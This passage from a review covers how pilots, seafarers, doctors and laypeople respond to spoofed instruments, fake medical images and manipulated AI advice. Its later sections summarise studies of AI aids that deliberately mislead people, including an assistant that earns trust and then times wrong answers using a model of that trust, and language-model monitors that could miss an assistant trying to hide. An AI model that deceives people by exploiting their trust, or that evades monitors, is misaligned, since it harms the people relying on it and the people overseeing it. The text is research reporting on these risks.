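The researchers tried to trigger ten alerts on each flight using nonexistent aircraft. All but one pilot obeyed every command while the system was on the full setting. Those who switched to the alerts-only setting did so after an average of 4.5 false commands (standard deviation 1.7), so most switched between the third and the sixth. Some later switched to standby, after a further 2.8 traffic alerts on average. Two pilots skipped the middle setting and turned the system off directly, one after three commands and the other after six. By the end, four pilots were still on the full setting, 15 had alerts only and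 11 had turned the system off.

Pilots' behaviour probably changed more abruptly than their opinion of the system did. One spoke of a "crying wolf" effect, even though pilots must act on the commands. Most realised the aircraft were false because they moved strangely, the controller could not see them and the commands came far too often. Some said they normally received at most one such command a year.

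Because genuine commands are so rare, repeated ones are strong evidence that something is wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that one flight in 500 involves a genuine command, and that one in 100,000 has a fault or an attack that causes a stream of false ones. After the first command, the odds are still 200 to 1 that it is genuine. After a second on the same flight, a false stream is 2.5 times as likely as two genuine commands, and after a third it is 1,250 times as likely as three. Genuine commands may come in clusters, which would weaken this evidence. Even so, the pilots had good reason to suspect the system by the third command, and on average they obeyed one or two more after that.

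The pilots were not necessarily too slow, because a real conflict can also occur during an attack. If one flight in 500 has a genuine command and the attacker adds ten false ones to every flight, about one command in 5,000 is genuine, even if the pilot is certain that an attack is under way. Obeying every command is then the better policy if ignoring a genuine one is more than 5,000 times as bad as a needless manoeuvre. A collision would kill hundreds of people, but many ignored commands would not lead to one. Needless manoeuvres can also injure unbelted passengers, or bring the aircraft close to real traffic and set off further commands. Three of the four pilots who stayed on the full setting believed that the commands were false but thought that lowering the setting was riskier. The fourth did not know that the simulator allowed the setting to be lowered.

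Switching to alerts only was a reasonable response to five false commands within half an hour. It stopped the compulsory climbs and descents, and the pilots could still see nearby traffic on the display, look out of the window and ask the controller. However, they lost manoeuvres coordinated with the other aircraft's system. That loss is easier to accept in cruise, where controllers keep aircraft apart by radar, than in the crowded sky near an airport.

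Standby turned off collision protection. The system would not have warned pilots about a real aircraft on a collision course, and it could not have coordinated with the other aircraft's system on which should climb. Pilots chose standby because the false alerts continued on the middle setting and distracted them from flying. They had no checklist for false collision warnings. An attacker who wanted aircraft to fly without collision protection would have succeeded with 11 of the 30 pilots.

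Other responses created new risks. Six pilots took evasive action beyond what the system commanded, and some of them climbed above their planned altitude or turned to avoid aircraft that were not there. Two returned to the airport they had left. Pilots considered this attack the most serious. Twenty-eight thought it had made the flight less safe, compared with 19 for the false glideslope and 14 for the terrain warning.

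None of the flights included a genuine conflict or danger of hitting the ground, so pilots could switch off a warning without consequence. The experiment measured how quickly compliance falls when every alarm is false. It could not show whether sceptical pilots would still have recognised a true alarm, so it could not distinguish a stricter criterion for responding to alarms from better sensitivity to the difference between true and false ones.

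Real crews might also respond more slowly. The volunteers knew the study was about cyberattacks, but not which systems the researchers would attack or when. They all faced the attacks in the same order, and the experimenter explained each one after the flight, so they may have learned from the earlier attacks to suspect the later ones. The weather was the same on every flight and good enough for them to check their position by eye. On the other hand, they had no second pilot to help diagnose the problem, and 26 of the 30 felt at least somewhat limited by the simulator. Nearly all told the experimenter they would act the same way in a real aircraft, but they might have answered someone else differently.

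### True and false warnings of an attack

Gontar and colleagues told their 22 pilots that the study was about cockpit design, so they did not expect an attack. The pilots flew by hand towards a radio beacon near Munich and had to turn left 3.8 nautical miles before reaching it. A needle in the cockpit points to the beacon and swings 180 degrees as the aircraft passes over it. For half the pilots, the researchers made the needle swing when the beacon was still eight miles ahead. Pilots who believed the needle would think they had missed their turn and turn at once, several miles too early. They could have discovered the error by checking other beacons or descending below the cloud to look at the ground.

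Each pilot flew the approach five times, but only two flights counted. On one of these, a controller warned the pilot 11 miles from the beacon that the aircraft "could be under a cyber-attack that might have compromised your systems". The controller then banned further radio contact for security reasons, so the pilot could not ask what was wrong. On the other flight, the pilot received no warning. The warning was true for the group under attack and false for the others. Even when true, it was misleading because it referred to the aircraft's systems, while the false signal came from a beacon on the ground.

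The researchers excluded one pilot who did not meet the entry requirements. The other 21 produced these results, with workload and gaze figures from slightly fewer of them because of technical problems:

| | Correct turn | Workload (0–100) | Share of gaze on navigation instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no warning | 11 of 11 | 24 | 27% |
| No attack, false warning | 8 of 11 | 37 | 23% |
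| Attack, no warning | 4 of 10 | 49 | 47% |
| Attack, true warning | 7 of 10 | 42 | 39% |

The attack misled pilots. Gontar and colleagues combined the warned and unwarned flights and found significantly more wrong turns under attack (p = 0.04), but that test counts each pilot twice, as if they were two people. In the unwarned flights alone, where each pilot counts once, the evidence is stronger (p ≈ 0.004). None of the pilots considered an attack while trying to solve the problem.

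The effect of the warning is much less certain. Among the ten pilots under attack, for whom the warning was true, three more turned correctly with it than without it. Among the 11 who were not under attack, for whom it was false, three fewer did. Neither difference was significant, and overall pilots turned correctly in 15 of 21 flights both with and without a warning. In the group that was not under attack, three pilots did worse with the warning and none did better, a split that would happen by chance about one time in four. The evidence from the attacked group is no stronger. The pattern makes sense, because a true warning explains a strange reading and a false one makes sound readings look suspicious, but there were too few pilots to establish it.

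If the two effects are real and about this large, and a mistake during an attack is as serious as one caused by a false warning, warnings do more good than harm only when more than about 48% of them are true. Warnings of rare events seldom reach that level. In the earlier example of an excellent aid that watches for a rare threat, only 9% of the alarms were true. A hundred such warnings would prevent about three wrong turns and cause about 25. If a mistake during an attack were ten times as serious as one caused by a false warning, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and these warnings would be barely worth giving.

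Gontar and colleagues found firmer evidence that warnings affect workload. A false warning raised it from 24 to 37 (p = 0.003), because pilots had to look for a problem that did not exist. The evidence that a true warning reduces workload is weaker. Workload fell from 49 to 42, but this was barely significant even on a one-sided test (p = 0.049).

Eye-tracking showed that in the 25 seconds after the attack began, unwarned pilots directed 35% of their gaze at the basic flying instruments, such as speed and altitude, compared with 60% for unwarned pilots who were not under attack. A false warning reduced the share almost as much, to 39%. Suspicion is meant to make operators look for more evidence, but these pilots were flying by hand, and the search distracted them from keeping the aircraft safe.

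Unwarned pilots also trusted the system less under attack, rating their trust at 3.95 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.49 without an attack. Warnings made no clear difference to trust. A single false warning did not measurably reduce it, but Smith's pilots show that repeated ones can quickly lead people to switch a system off.

The two groups also differed in experience. Pilots under attack had flown 6,063 hours on average, and the others had flown 951. Their extra experience should have helped the attacked pilots, in which case the attack did more harm than the results show. But they had to fly by hand, following a needle, and years with an autopilot can weaken that skill. The imbalance matters more when comparing true warnings with false ones, because only the less experienced group received false warnings, and senior pilots might have been harder to confuse. Pilots under attack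 also saw the same false needle on both of the flights that counted, so some may have learned from the first.

Participants wanted the warning to name the affected components and describe the likely consequences. Under the discounting formula, these details would let a pilot raise q for the beacon without raising it for the other instruments. A vague warning raises q for everything in the cockpit, including whatever the pilot might use as a check. It is unclear whether controllers could supply these details. None of the controllers in Hagl et al.'s simulated-attack experiment at the Malmö control centre had received training on cyberattacks against air traffic systems.

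### Later experiments with student pilots, drone operators and ships' officers

In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) put 30 student pilots through three attacks in a simulated Cessna. One led them towards the wrong airport, another led them towards the wrong runway in poor weather, and the third made their speed appear to fall to zero soon after take-off. At first, all the students seemed to assume that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. The pilots near Munich had not considered an attack either.

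Beginners took an average of 52 seconds to respond to the anomaly, compared with 47 seconds for students with a private licence and 42 for those with a commercial licence or instructor rating. The more experienced students also handled the attacks better and were more likely to radio for help when unsure, but responding quickly did not mean they had identified the cause. Durieux and colleagues report that the differences in response time were highly statistically significant, but the critical value they used does not fit a comparison of three groups of this size, so the ten-second gap between the beginners and the most experienced group is only a rough guide.

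The simulated attacks were also unrealistic in ways that affect the result. An aircraft's airspeed indicator relies on air pressure, so GPS spoofing alone would not make it drop to zero. Students who suspected an instrument or engine failure therefore had good reason to. In the flight towards the wrong airport, the simulator could not falsify the map, so students who compared the two screens could see they were off course. The researchers had also removed all alarms and the air traffic controller, either of which might have helped.

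Drone operators can sometimes use the camera as an independent check on a drone's GPS position. In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019), participants helped to detect GPS spoofing by using what they saw to work out where a drone really was. The researchers identified two main strategies and found no significant difference in how often they led to a correct answer. Operators may therefore not need one fixed routine, provided that they have a source of information the spoofed signal cannot change.

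Knowing about attacks may also make people's distrust more selective. Pyke and Rovira (2021), in *Predicting individual differences to cyber attacks*, gave computer users scenarios such as ransomware and fraudulent emails. The more knowledgeable users were more inclined to trust technology in general but trusted it less in the attack scenarios. This pattern is closer to calibrated trust than blanket suspicion is, but the participants only read about attacks, whereas pilots must respond to them while flying.

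The best recent evidence on preparing people for an attack comes from shipping. In *Utilising EEG and eye-tracking in maritime GNSS spoofing incidents*, Kurt, Farag and colleagues (2026) had 61 qualified seafarers navigate the Istanbul Strait in a bridge simulator that showed them false satellite positions. One group was briefed on cyberattacks beforehand, and the other received a routine briefing. Those briefed on cyberattacks did better on a combined performance measure (p < 0.001), and more of them completed the passage safely. They checked their position against other sources more often and relied less on the main electronic display. They also reported more suspicion, and brain recordings indicated that they were more vigilant (p = 0.027) and less stressed.

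These results are more encouraging than those from Munich, perhaps because the seafarers learned about the possible attack before the voyage and could think about what to check. The pilots heard a vague warning a few miles before a turn, while flying by hand. A general briefing is also less likely to be false, because spoofing is possible on any voyage, whereas a controller who announces a suspected attack on a particular aircraft may well be wrong.

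But every seafarer in the experiment by Kurt and colleagues saw false positions, so extra suspicion could only help. Without a group that saw correct positions, we cannot tell whether the briefing taught people to recognise a false position or made them more likely to doubt any position. The difference matters because the pilots who turned wrongly after a false warning had working instruments. Most ships and aircraft are not under attack on most days, and a crew that doubts a correct position in a narrow strait could also run aground.

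## Can people recognise manipulated AI advice?

Unlike the Istanbul Strait experiment, studies of fake medical images usually include genuine ones, so researchers can tell whether people are better at recognising fakes or just more doubtful of every image. A scan is not itself advice, but doctors and AI aids both work from it, so someone who alters it can mislead both.

### Tampered CT scans before and after a warning

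In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky and colleagues added cancers to 30 CT scans of lungs and removed them from another 30. They then asked three radiologists, who did not know about the changes, to diagnose these scans and 20 untouched ones. The added cancers fooled the radiologists 99.2% of the time and the removals 95.8%. The radiologists got 59 of 60 diagnoses right on the untouched scans, so carelessness does not explain the errors. They thought a third of the added cancers called for immediate surgery or a biopsy, and the more experienced radiologists judged the fake cancers to be more dangerous. Only one radiologist mentioned anything odd, some noise near one of the removals.

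The researchers also tested a prize-winning AI model for lung cancer screening, and it treated the fake cancers as real in all 30 scans. The model would therefore have confirmed a radiologist's false diagnosis, because both would have relied on the same altered scan.

The researchers then told the radiologists about the tampering and asked them to find it in 20 more scans. Added cancers still fooled them 70% of the time, and removed cancers 90%. When asked whether a cancer was real or fake, they were right 61% of the time. That set held 12 real cancers and seven fake ones, so someone who called every cancer real would have scored about 63%.

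The three radiologists did worse on the removals. Between them, they spotted two of 30 places where a cancer had been removed, and wrongly reported a removal in five of 23 places where there had never been a cancer. With so few readers and scans, the difference between these rates could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the radiologists could detect removals. They also had little confidence in their answers, and Mirsky and colleagues thought that a radiologist so likely to be wrong might choose not to report a suspicion.

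Encouragingly, one radiologist noticed a pattern that revealed several of the fakes. The same radiologist later looked at 20 scans containing ten real cancers and ten much cruder forgeries, and caught all the forgeries but also called three of the real cancers fake.

### Fake images from newer models

*Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes how Mickael Tordjman of Mount Sinai in New York and his colleagues tested 17 radiologists from six countries on 264 X-rays, half of them made by AI. The radiologists first rated the technical quality of a set of images without knowing the study's purpose. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, only seven said that some images looked AI-generated. Once they knew that the set included AI-generated images, they told real from fake with 75% accuracy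 on average, and individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%. They averaged 70% on a second set, whose fakes came from a model built for chest X-rays, according to ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026).

Accuracy alone does not show whether the readers mistook fakes for genuine images or genuine images for fakes. Three other studies give separate figures for fake and genuine images, enough to calculate sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c). Here a higher c means readers were more reluctant to call an image fake.

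| Readers | Images | Fakes called fake | Real images called fake | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 endoscopists | Bowel polyps | 66% | 20% | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 radiologists | Chest X-rays | 45% | 8% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 24 biomedical researchers | Laboratory results | 38.5% | 38.5% | 0 | 0.3 |

The endoscopists in *Assessing realism of artificial intelligence-generated colorectal polyp images* (2026) worked in 14 countries, and most had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the radiologists on fakes made with general-purpose image models from OpenAI and Google. The two groups were about equally good at telling real from fake. The radiologists caught fewer fakes because they were much more willing to accept an image as real, although four-fifths of the images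 they saw were synthetic. They had not been told the proportion and probably assumed that most of the X-rays were genuine, as they are in a hospital. They caught only 30% of the hardest set of fakes.

The researchers in the last row could not tell real images from altered ones. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed them 52 published images and 52 altered copies in which the result of the experiment appeared reversed. The researchers all had doctorates and reviewed papers for journals, but they called real and altered images fake equally often. This was a hard test because Luo and colleagues had discarded the forgeries that failed, as a real forger presumably would.

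### Does a warning sharpen judgement or only spread doubt?

Suppose a hospital warned Wang's radiologists about fakes, and the warning changed only their criterion, so that they no longer favoured either answer. With a d′ of 1.3, they would catch 74% of fakes instead of 45%, but would also doubt 26% of real X-rays instead of 8%. In a test with equal numbers of each, their accuracy would rise from 69% to 74%, even though they were no better at telling fakes from real X-rays. A higher score after a warning therefore does not show that people have learned to recognise fakes.

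Warning radiologists about fakes causes many more false alarms for each extra fake caught when fakes are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 X-rays were fake, radiologists would catch 45 of them without the warning and wrongly suspect about 7,600 real ones. With the warning, they would catch 74 and wrongly suspect about 25,600, or roughly 600 more false alarms for each extra fake caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how quickly somebody can check a suspected X-ray, but no radiologist could investigate a quarter of all X-rays and still do the rest of the job.

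Warnings sometimes make people more suspicious without helping them tell what is false. In *Echoes of Doubt*, an online experiment with 897 Canadian adults, participants watched short videos explaining generative AI and how people can use it to make political disinformation or art. The videos made participants more likely to call online news false, but a signal detection analysis showed no improvement in their ability to tell genuine news from false. They must therefore have disbelieved more genuine news as well. These participants already leaned slightly towards calling news false, unlike the radiologists, who leaned towards accepting X-rays.

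Judging news stories differs greatly from making decisions in a cockpit or a hospital, and these videos covered what AI can do in general, without identifying suspect stories or explaining what to look for. But the result is consistent with the cockpit warning experiment, where false warnings seemed to mislead pilots, and the Canadian sample was more than 40 times as large.

More specific information might improve sensitivity. Tordjman told RSNA that fake X-rays often look "too perfect", with overly smooth bones, very symmetrical lungs and unusually clean fractures. His team has published a set of examples with quizzes for training doctors. Nobody has yet shown how much such training helps or how long the benefit lasts, and these clues may disappear when the next image model comes out. A radiologist trained to look for smooth bones would then trust the newer fakes more than they would have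 before the training.

Wang and colleagues showed their radiologists fake X-rays they had missed, each beside the corresponding real one, and asked which was which. The radiologists then identified more of the fakes. This task was easier, since someone guessing between two images is right half the time. A doctor checking a suspicious scan also rarely has the real one to compare it with.

### Explanations that steer decisions without seeming odd

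An adversary can manipulate an AI adviser's reasons without changing the evidence or the answer. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) tested this. Each participant judged 15 cases in one of four tasks: predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, judging whether a text was politically biased, or judging whether a text was toxic. For each case, an AI model gave an answer and showed how much each fact or word had contributed to it.

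In the main comparison, everyone saw answers from the same AI model, but 603 people saw explanations from two standard methods and 310 saw altered ones. Li and Yin altered these explanations to push decisions against one group, for example to make people predict reoffending for Black defendants and not for white ones. They then compared how often participants made each kind of mistake about each group.

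The altered explanations made decisions significantly less fair in three of the four tasks, each on one of two measures of fairness. The effect in the toxicity task was only marginal (p < 0.1). The text gives significance levels, but the size of the changes appears only in charts, so the experiment is better evidence that altered explanations can change decisions than of how much they change them.

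Afterwards, participants rated the explanations for usefulness, transparency and several other qualities, and said how far they trusted the AI. In three tasks, people who had seen altered explanations gave much the same ratings as everyone else. In the toxicity task, they trusted the AI less than people who had seen one of the standard kinds of explanation (p < 0.01). People also did best at this task, with more than 80% of their decisions correct when they saw ordinary explanations. They may have noticed a bad reason more easily because they could judge the text for themselves.

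Li and Yin conclude that people generally did not notice anything wrong. This is probably true, but the evidence is indirect. None of the rating questions was about whether anything seemed suspicious, and each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so nobody could compare a normal one with an altered one. A person could find an explanation slightly strange and still give it four out of five for usefulness.

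Li and Yin also showed a further 276 people explanations that the pair had altered to steer them towards the answer more likely to be right. Accuracy improved in every task except toxicity, and people's ratings of these explanations didn't differ from those of ordinary ones either. How satisfied someone is with an explanation therefore doesn't show whether it is steering them well, badly or not at all.

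### Trust in wrong answers with persuasive explanations

In a 2026 experiment by Fan and colleagues, 205 participants each saw 40 exam-style questions with an AI's answer and explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they had based their rating on.

About 65% of the ratings rested on the explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. These are the ratings that were almost the same for right and wrong answers. But people who find an error are likely to say that they relied on their own knowledge, so this group leaves out many of the errors that participants caught. When Fan and colleagues looked at all the ratings together, people trusted right answers about 0.4 points more than wrong ones. They could tell the difference a little, and much better in some circumstances than in others:

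| Average trust (1 to 7) | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings based on prior knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |

Participants trusted wrong answers more than right ones in medicine and business, and also on the hardest questions, where the gap was 0.2 points. Operators most want advice on questions they can't answer themselves, and on those questions participants' trust did not indicate whether the answer was correct.

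These figures are less certain than they look. The ten right answers were spread over seven fields, so each participant rated only one or two right answers in any field. Much of the analysis also treats 40 ratings by one person as if they came from 40 people, which makes small differences seem more reliable than they are. The main comparison is between right and wrong answers, so it cannot show how much trust a wrong answer would have received without an explanation. Participants only rated their trust and never had to act on an answer, whereas Li and Yin measured decisions and found that they changed while the ratings did not.

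Some participants grew more sceptical. Average trust fell from about 4.9 at the start to 4.5 near the end, a small drop given that three in four of the answers they read were wrong. Younger people distinguished least between right and wrong answers. Those aged 18 to 24 trusted wrong answers only 0.14 points less than right ones, while those over 65, a small group, trusted them 1.07 points less.

Fan and colleagues also report that trust fell to about 2 after a participant had detected ten attacks in a row. But they counted any trust rating of 3 or below as a detection. Someone who distrusted every answer would "detect" every attack and also give the next answer a low rating, so the fall may partly reflect participants who were distrustful from the start.

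### When an induced error does most harm to trust

An adversary may also want people to reject a sound aid. Lu, Li and colleagues, in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* (2023), tested whether it matters which cases the aid gets wrong. They asked 225 online workers to identify birds in photographs. The workers gave an answer, saw an AI model's answer and could then change their own. The model was normally right 96% of the time, but the researchers made it fail on five of the first 16 pictures. For some workers these were pictures that most people find easy, and for others they were chosen at random.

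In the next ten pictures, the model was always right. Workers who had seen it fail on easy pictures agreed with it less often (p = 0.031), although agreeing would now have given them a perfect score. The effect was small, with the choice of pictures explaining about 2% of the variation between workers. Those who had seen the model fail on easy pictures also reported slightly less trust, but this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07), and the switching rate did not differ significantly. It made no clear difference whether the model's wrong answer was a random bird or the one the picture resembled least.

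Every worker saw five induced errors, so the experiment compares different choices of errors and does not measure how much the errors reduced trust overall. Errors reduce trust faster than successes restore it, but only if people notice them. A worker who is sure that a bird is a gull knows the model is wrong when it names another species, but may never suspect a mistake about an unfamiliar sparrow.

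An adversary who wants operators to follow bad advice does best to keep the aid accurate on easy cases, where operators would notice a mistake. An adversary who wants operators to abandon the aid has reason to make it fail on those cases. An operator who judges an aid by its obvious mistakes may therefore keep a compromised aid and reject a sound one.

### An assistant that kept track of its teammates' trust

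The experiment that most closely resembles a sustained deception used a trivia game. In *Learning to Lie* (2025, later published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026), Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues put 75 university students into 25 teams of three and gave each team an AI assistant. In each of 25 rounds, the players answered a question alone, saw the assistant's answer and discussed it. Each player then divided influence points among the humans and the assistant, and the team scored the points given to whoever was right. The players saw the correct answer after every round.

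For ten rounds the assistant was helpful and right 75% of the time. In the last 15 rounds it tried to lower the team's score, using a model of how the players' trust would change to decide when to give wrong advice. Like the enemy in Sobel's model, it could exploit its good record. The players did not know that it might deliberately give them bad advice, though they knew that they had to form their own opinion of it.

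The assistant had two versions. One predicted trust with a model learned from data on human players, and the 13 teams that faced it scored significantly lower than before (p < 0.01). The other used a simpler model from psychology. The 12 teams that faced it also scored lower, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

The students came to distrust the more damaging assistant, giving fewer and fewer points to the answers it chose (p < 0.001 for the downward trend), but by then most of the harm was done. They also did not learn to give more weight to their best player or less to their worst. When the assistant gave a wrong answer, it usually repeated one from a teammate with a good record, so the team saw two apparently independent sources agree. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that this may also have reduced that teammate's influence.

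Some of the drop in score would have happened without deliberate manipulation, because the teams had lost an adviser that was right three times in four. Even a team that ignored the bad advice from the start would have lost that help. The experiment had no teams whose assistant simply became less accurate at random, and none that played all 25 rounds with a helpful one, so fatigue or harder questions could also have contributed. The best evidence that the timing of the false advice mattered is that one version did significantly more damage than the other (p < 0.05).

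Like the participants in Yang's experiment, the students soon learned the right answer. Operators who have to wait to learn the right answer would presumably take much longer to become suspicious.

### What comes from simulations and language models

Some results in this field involve no new human participants. After the bird experiment, Lu and colleagues designed a program to time each error, and found that it did better than simpler strategies on datasets of earlier human behaviour. This test, like Fan and colleagues' 2025 simulation of attack timing, depended on assumptions about how people's trust changes, and real people may become suspicious in ways such models leave out.

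Musaffar and colleagues replayed their trivia games to several language models, which saw the players' answers and conversations and distributed the points. The same lies lowered the models' scores too, so an AI moderator would not have been a safe replacement for the team's own judgement.

Language models did better when asked directly whether the assistant was hostile. Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026), in *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs*, gave several models records of the same games with the trivia questions left out. From ten rounds at a time, the best model told helpful from hostile behaviour with 82% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. From single rounds, every model without special training called the assistant helpful every time. The radiologists who studied chest X-rays leaned the same way, though less completely. The students never had to judge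 whether the assistant was hostile, so nobody knows whether people reading the same records would do better than the models. The assistant was not trying to hide from such a monitor, and the researchers warn that an assistant that tried might escape detection.

### Would trained operators do better?

Most of the people who received manipulated advice in these experiments were students or online workers with little to lose. Li and Yin paid participants $1.20 for the session, plus a $1 bonus for accuracy above 85%. Participants' mistakes, such as misidentifying a sparrow, endangered no one, and they didn't have to defend their decisions to a superior. Higher stakes could make people check more carefully, but they often come with time pressure, which makes checking harder.

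The participants also had little reason to consider an adversary. The experiments are therefore a fair test of how staff would respond to a first, unexpected attack on a hospital, but a poor test of how an air-defence crew would respond, since it expects deception every day. None of the experiments on advice measured how well people could separate manipulated advice from sound advice after being warned that an enemy might control some of it.

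Professional knowledge should help people spot wrong answers, because the participants who relied on what they already knew were much better at telling wrong answers from right ones, and a doctor knows far more medicine than an online worker does. But knowing a subject does not seem to help much in recognising a forgery. Tordjman's radiologists had between 0 and 40 years of experience, which made no difference to their accuracy, although specialists in bones and muscles did better than others. In *When expertise fails* (2026), 31 dermatologists looked for one AI-generated picture of a skin disease among three real ones, and trainees found it more often than senior doctors. This is very weak evidence about experience because the test used only one fake picture. Once the experts knew which picture was fake, they could point out biological inconsistencies in it.

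A likely reason is that medical training teaches people to find disease in an image, not to ask where the image came from. A good forgery shows a plausible cancer, and it may be more convincing to a radiologist who knows better what a dangerous cancer looks like. A wrong answer to a medical question, by contrast, conflicts with something the doctor knows.

The evidence on professionals and current AI models therefore comes from research on fake images, not on manipulated advice. Wang and Luo tested doctors and researchers against image models from the past year or so, and their results leave little doubt that experts miss many good fakes. But their participants only judged whether images were genuine, and did not treat a patient or take advice from an AI. The experiments on manipulated advice used laypeople and older or simpler systems. Fan and colleagues wrote their explanations with Llama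 3.3, an open model from 2024, and the AI in the other experiments mostly gave a bare answer or a list of contributing factors. Newer models can write better arguments and answer follow-up questions, so a hostile one would have more ways to persuade a doctor, but the doctor would also have more chances to catch it in a contradiction.

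## Which procedures and designs make partial discounting possible?

A doctor who catches a hostile AI adviser in a contradiction still has to decide what to do with the rest of its advice. To give that advice partial weight, the doctor needs other evidence to compare it with, or a way to switch off the suspect part and keep the rest. Airline crews have some of the most detailed guidance on this, because many regularly fly through false satellite signals.

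### Checks with a separate input

The EU's aviation regulator advises crews near spoofed airspace to compare their GPS position with one from another source, and GPS time with another clock. The advice comes from a safety bulletin, EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026). It is not binding, and EASA does not consider the problem an unsafe condition that would justify a mandatory directive. Crews can choose among several checks:

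| Check | Source of its information | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Lights beside the runway | The angle from which the pilot sees them | Fog, and they help only near the end of the flight |
| Ground radio beacons | Transmitters at known places | Out of range, or forged |
| Inertial navigation | The aircraft's own movements since departure | Drifts over hours, or started from a false position |
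| Controller's radar | Radio signals timed from the ground | No coverage over oceans, or a busy controller |
| Wristwatch | A reliable clock before departure | Reveals only a false time |
| Handheld GPS receiver | The same satellites as the aircraft | The same false signal may reach it |

In the simulator experiment by Smith and colleagues, the runway lights exposed a false glideslope, but only about a minute before touchdown. Beacons and radar help earlier in the flight. Pilots relied on both when spoofing hit the Dallas area in 2022, according to GAO. Beacons are expensive to maintain, and satellite navigation had made many of them seem unnecessary. IATA now asks states to consider the risk of interference when they decide how many to keep.

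A check can easily lose its independence. An inertial unit measures the aircraft's movements and adds them to a starting position, so a false radio signal cannot directly alter those measurements. But OPSGROUP warns that the unit may automatically take its starting position from GPS. At an airport inside a spoofed area, the inertial position would then start with the same error as the GPS position, so the two would agree. OPSGROUP therefore advises crews there to turn off the GPS receiver before aligning the unit. Some newer aircraft, such as the Boeing 787, have hybrid units that combine inertial and GPS data, so their crews have to know which mode is in use.

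Other shared inputs are less obvious. Some flight computers tune radio beacons automatically and use GPS to check where the beacons are, so spoofing can disturb beacon navigation as well. EASA recommends that airlines look for this kind of dependence before flying into an affected area. If an aircraft relies on a backup for a broken system, the backup should not depend on satellite navigation, except on one flight to a place where engineers can repair the system.

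Comparing two devices can reveal an attack even when both rely on the same input. OPSGROUP suggests that crews carry a handheld GPS receiver and shield it from the horizon, where false signals usually come from. If it shows a different position from the aircraft's navigation system, spoofing is likely. A match is weak evidence against spoofing, because the false signal may have reached both receivers.

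Engineers have sometimes created a shared input while fixing an accidental fault. On some Airbus aircraft, the terrain-warning computer used to take its position from the flight management computer, whose errors caused false alerts and unnecessary go-arounds. Airbus' *Terrain awareness and warning systems operations based on GPS data* describes the fix, a direct link from GPS to the warning computer, which became standard in 2005 on new aircraft with one type of equipment. The link was an improvement when GPS errors were rare, but under spoofing it sends a false position to the warning computer even if the crew has disconnected GPS from the flight management computer.

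A defence against accidental errors can also work against an attacker. For flight tests, Airbus uses a filter that compares satellite positions with inertial ones and rejects those that don't fit. Its engineers wanted to remove errors caused by reflected signals, but the filter also rejects spoofed positions. When it rejects a position, it increases the stated uncertainty, so the user knows to trust the result less. A false position that moved slowly away from the true one would presumably be harder to reject, because inertial positions also drift slowly.

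Missile warning has relied on separate types of sensor for decades. US satellites detect the heat of a rocket's engine, and radars on the ground detect the missile itself. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live computers of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air-defence command, and screens at several command posts showed a large Soviet attack. The screens all showed the same thing because they received the same computer's output. Officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing, and ended the alert within minutes. No enemy had caused the error, but the check would have worked equally well against one who had corrupted only the central computer. The check's main limitation is time, because a radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon.

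Operators also need a rule for what to do when two channels disagree. Take two aids like the one in the earlier example, each with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, whose errors are independent. The table shows how often the operator would act:

| | Act only if both sound | Act if either sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 81% of threats, 0.25% of harmless cases | 99% of threats, 9.75% of harmless cases |
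| Adversary makes one always sound | 90% of threats, 5% of harmless cases | Every case |
| Adversary silences one | Never | 90% of threats, 5% of harmless cases |

Requiring alarms from both sensors makes sense before a nuclear launch, where acting on a false alarm would be catastrophic. It also limits the harm from a forged alarm. But an adversary who can silence one sensor can prevent any response. Operators who use this rule should treat a dead or jammed sensor as missing evidence rather than as a sign that nothing is there.

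### Messages that prove who sent them

Cryptography can stop an adversary from impersonating a trusted source. An attacker can copy an airliner's civil code, as the officers aboard Vincennes feared, but only equipment that holds the current codes can correctly answer an encrypted IFF query.

The text messages that pilots exchange with controllers and airlines lack comparable protection. GAO attributes their vulnerability to limitations in authentication, encryption and protocol design. It recommends stronger authentication for the data link that carries controllers' clearances and for ACARS, an older system for messages between aircraft and the ground. *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA had completed a formal risk assessment for only one of the eight radio-dependent systems that GAO reviewed. The US Department of Transportation has accepted all nine of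 GAO's recommendations. In the meantime, a crew that receives a strange clearance can confirm it with the controller by voice. Voice radio is not authenticated either, but an attacker would have to forge both channels and sound convincing.

Civil GPS signals have a similar weakness. FAA's *GPS Interference* describes them as easy to imitate because they follow open public standards, and notes that most devices "blindly" trust what they receive. Europe's Galileo satellites now sign their navigation messages, so a suitable receiver can reject invented orbital data. But the signature does not prove that the signal came straight from the satellite. If someone rebroadcasts a genuine signal with a delay, the signature can still be valid while the receiver calculates the wrong position.

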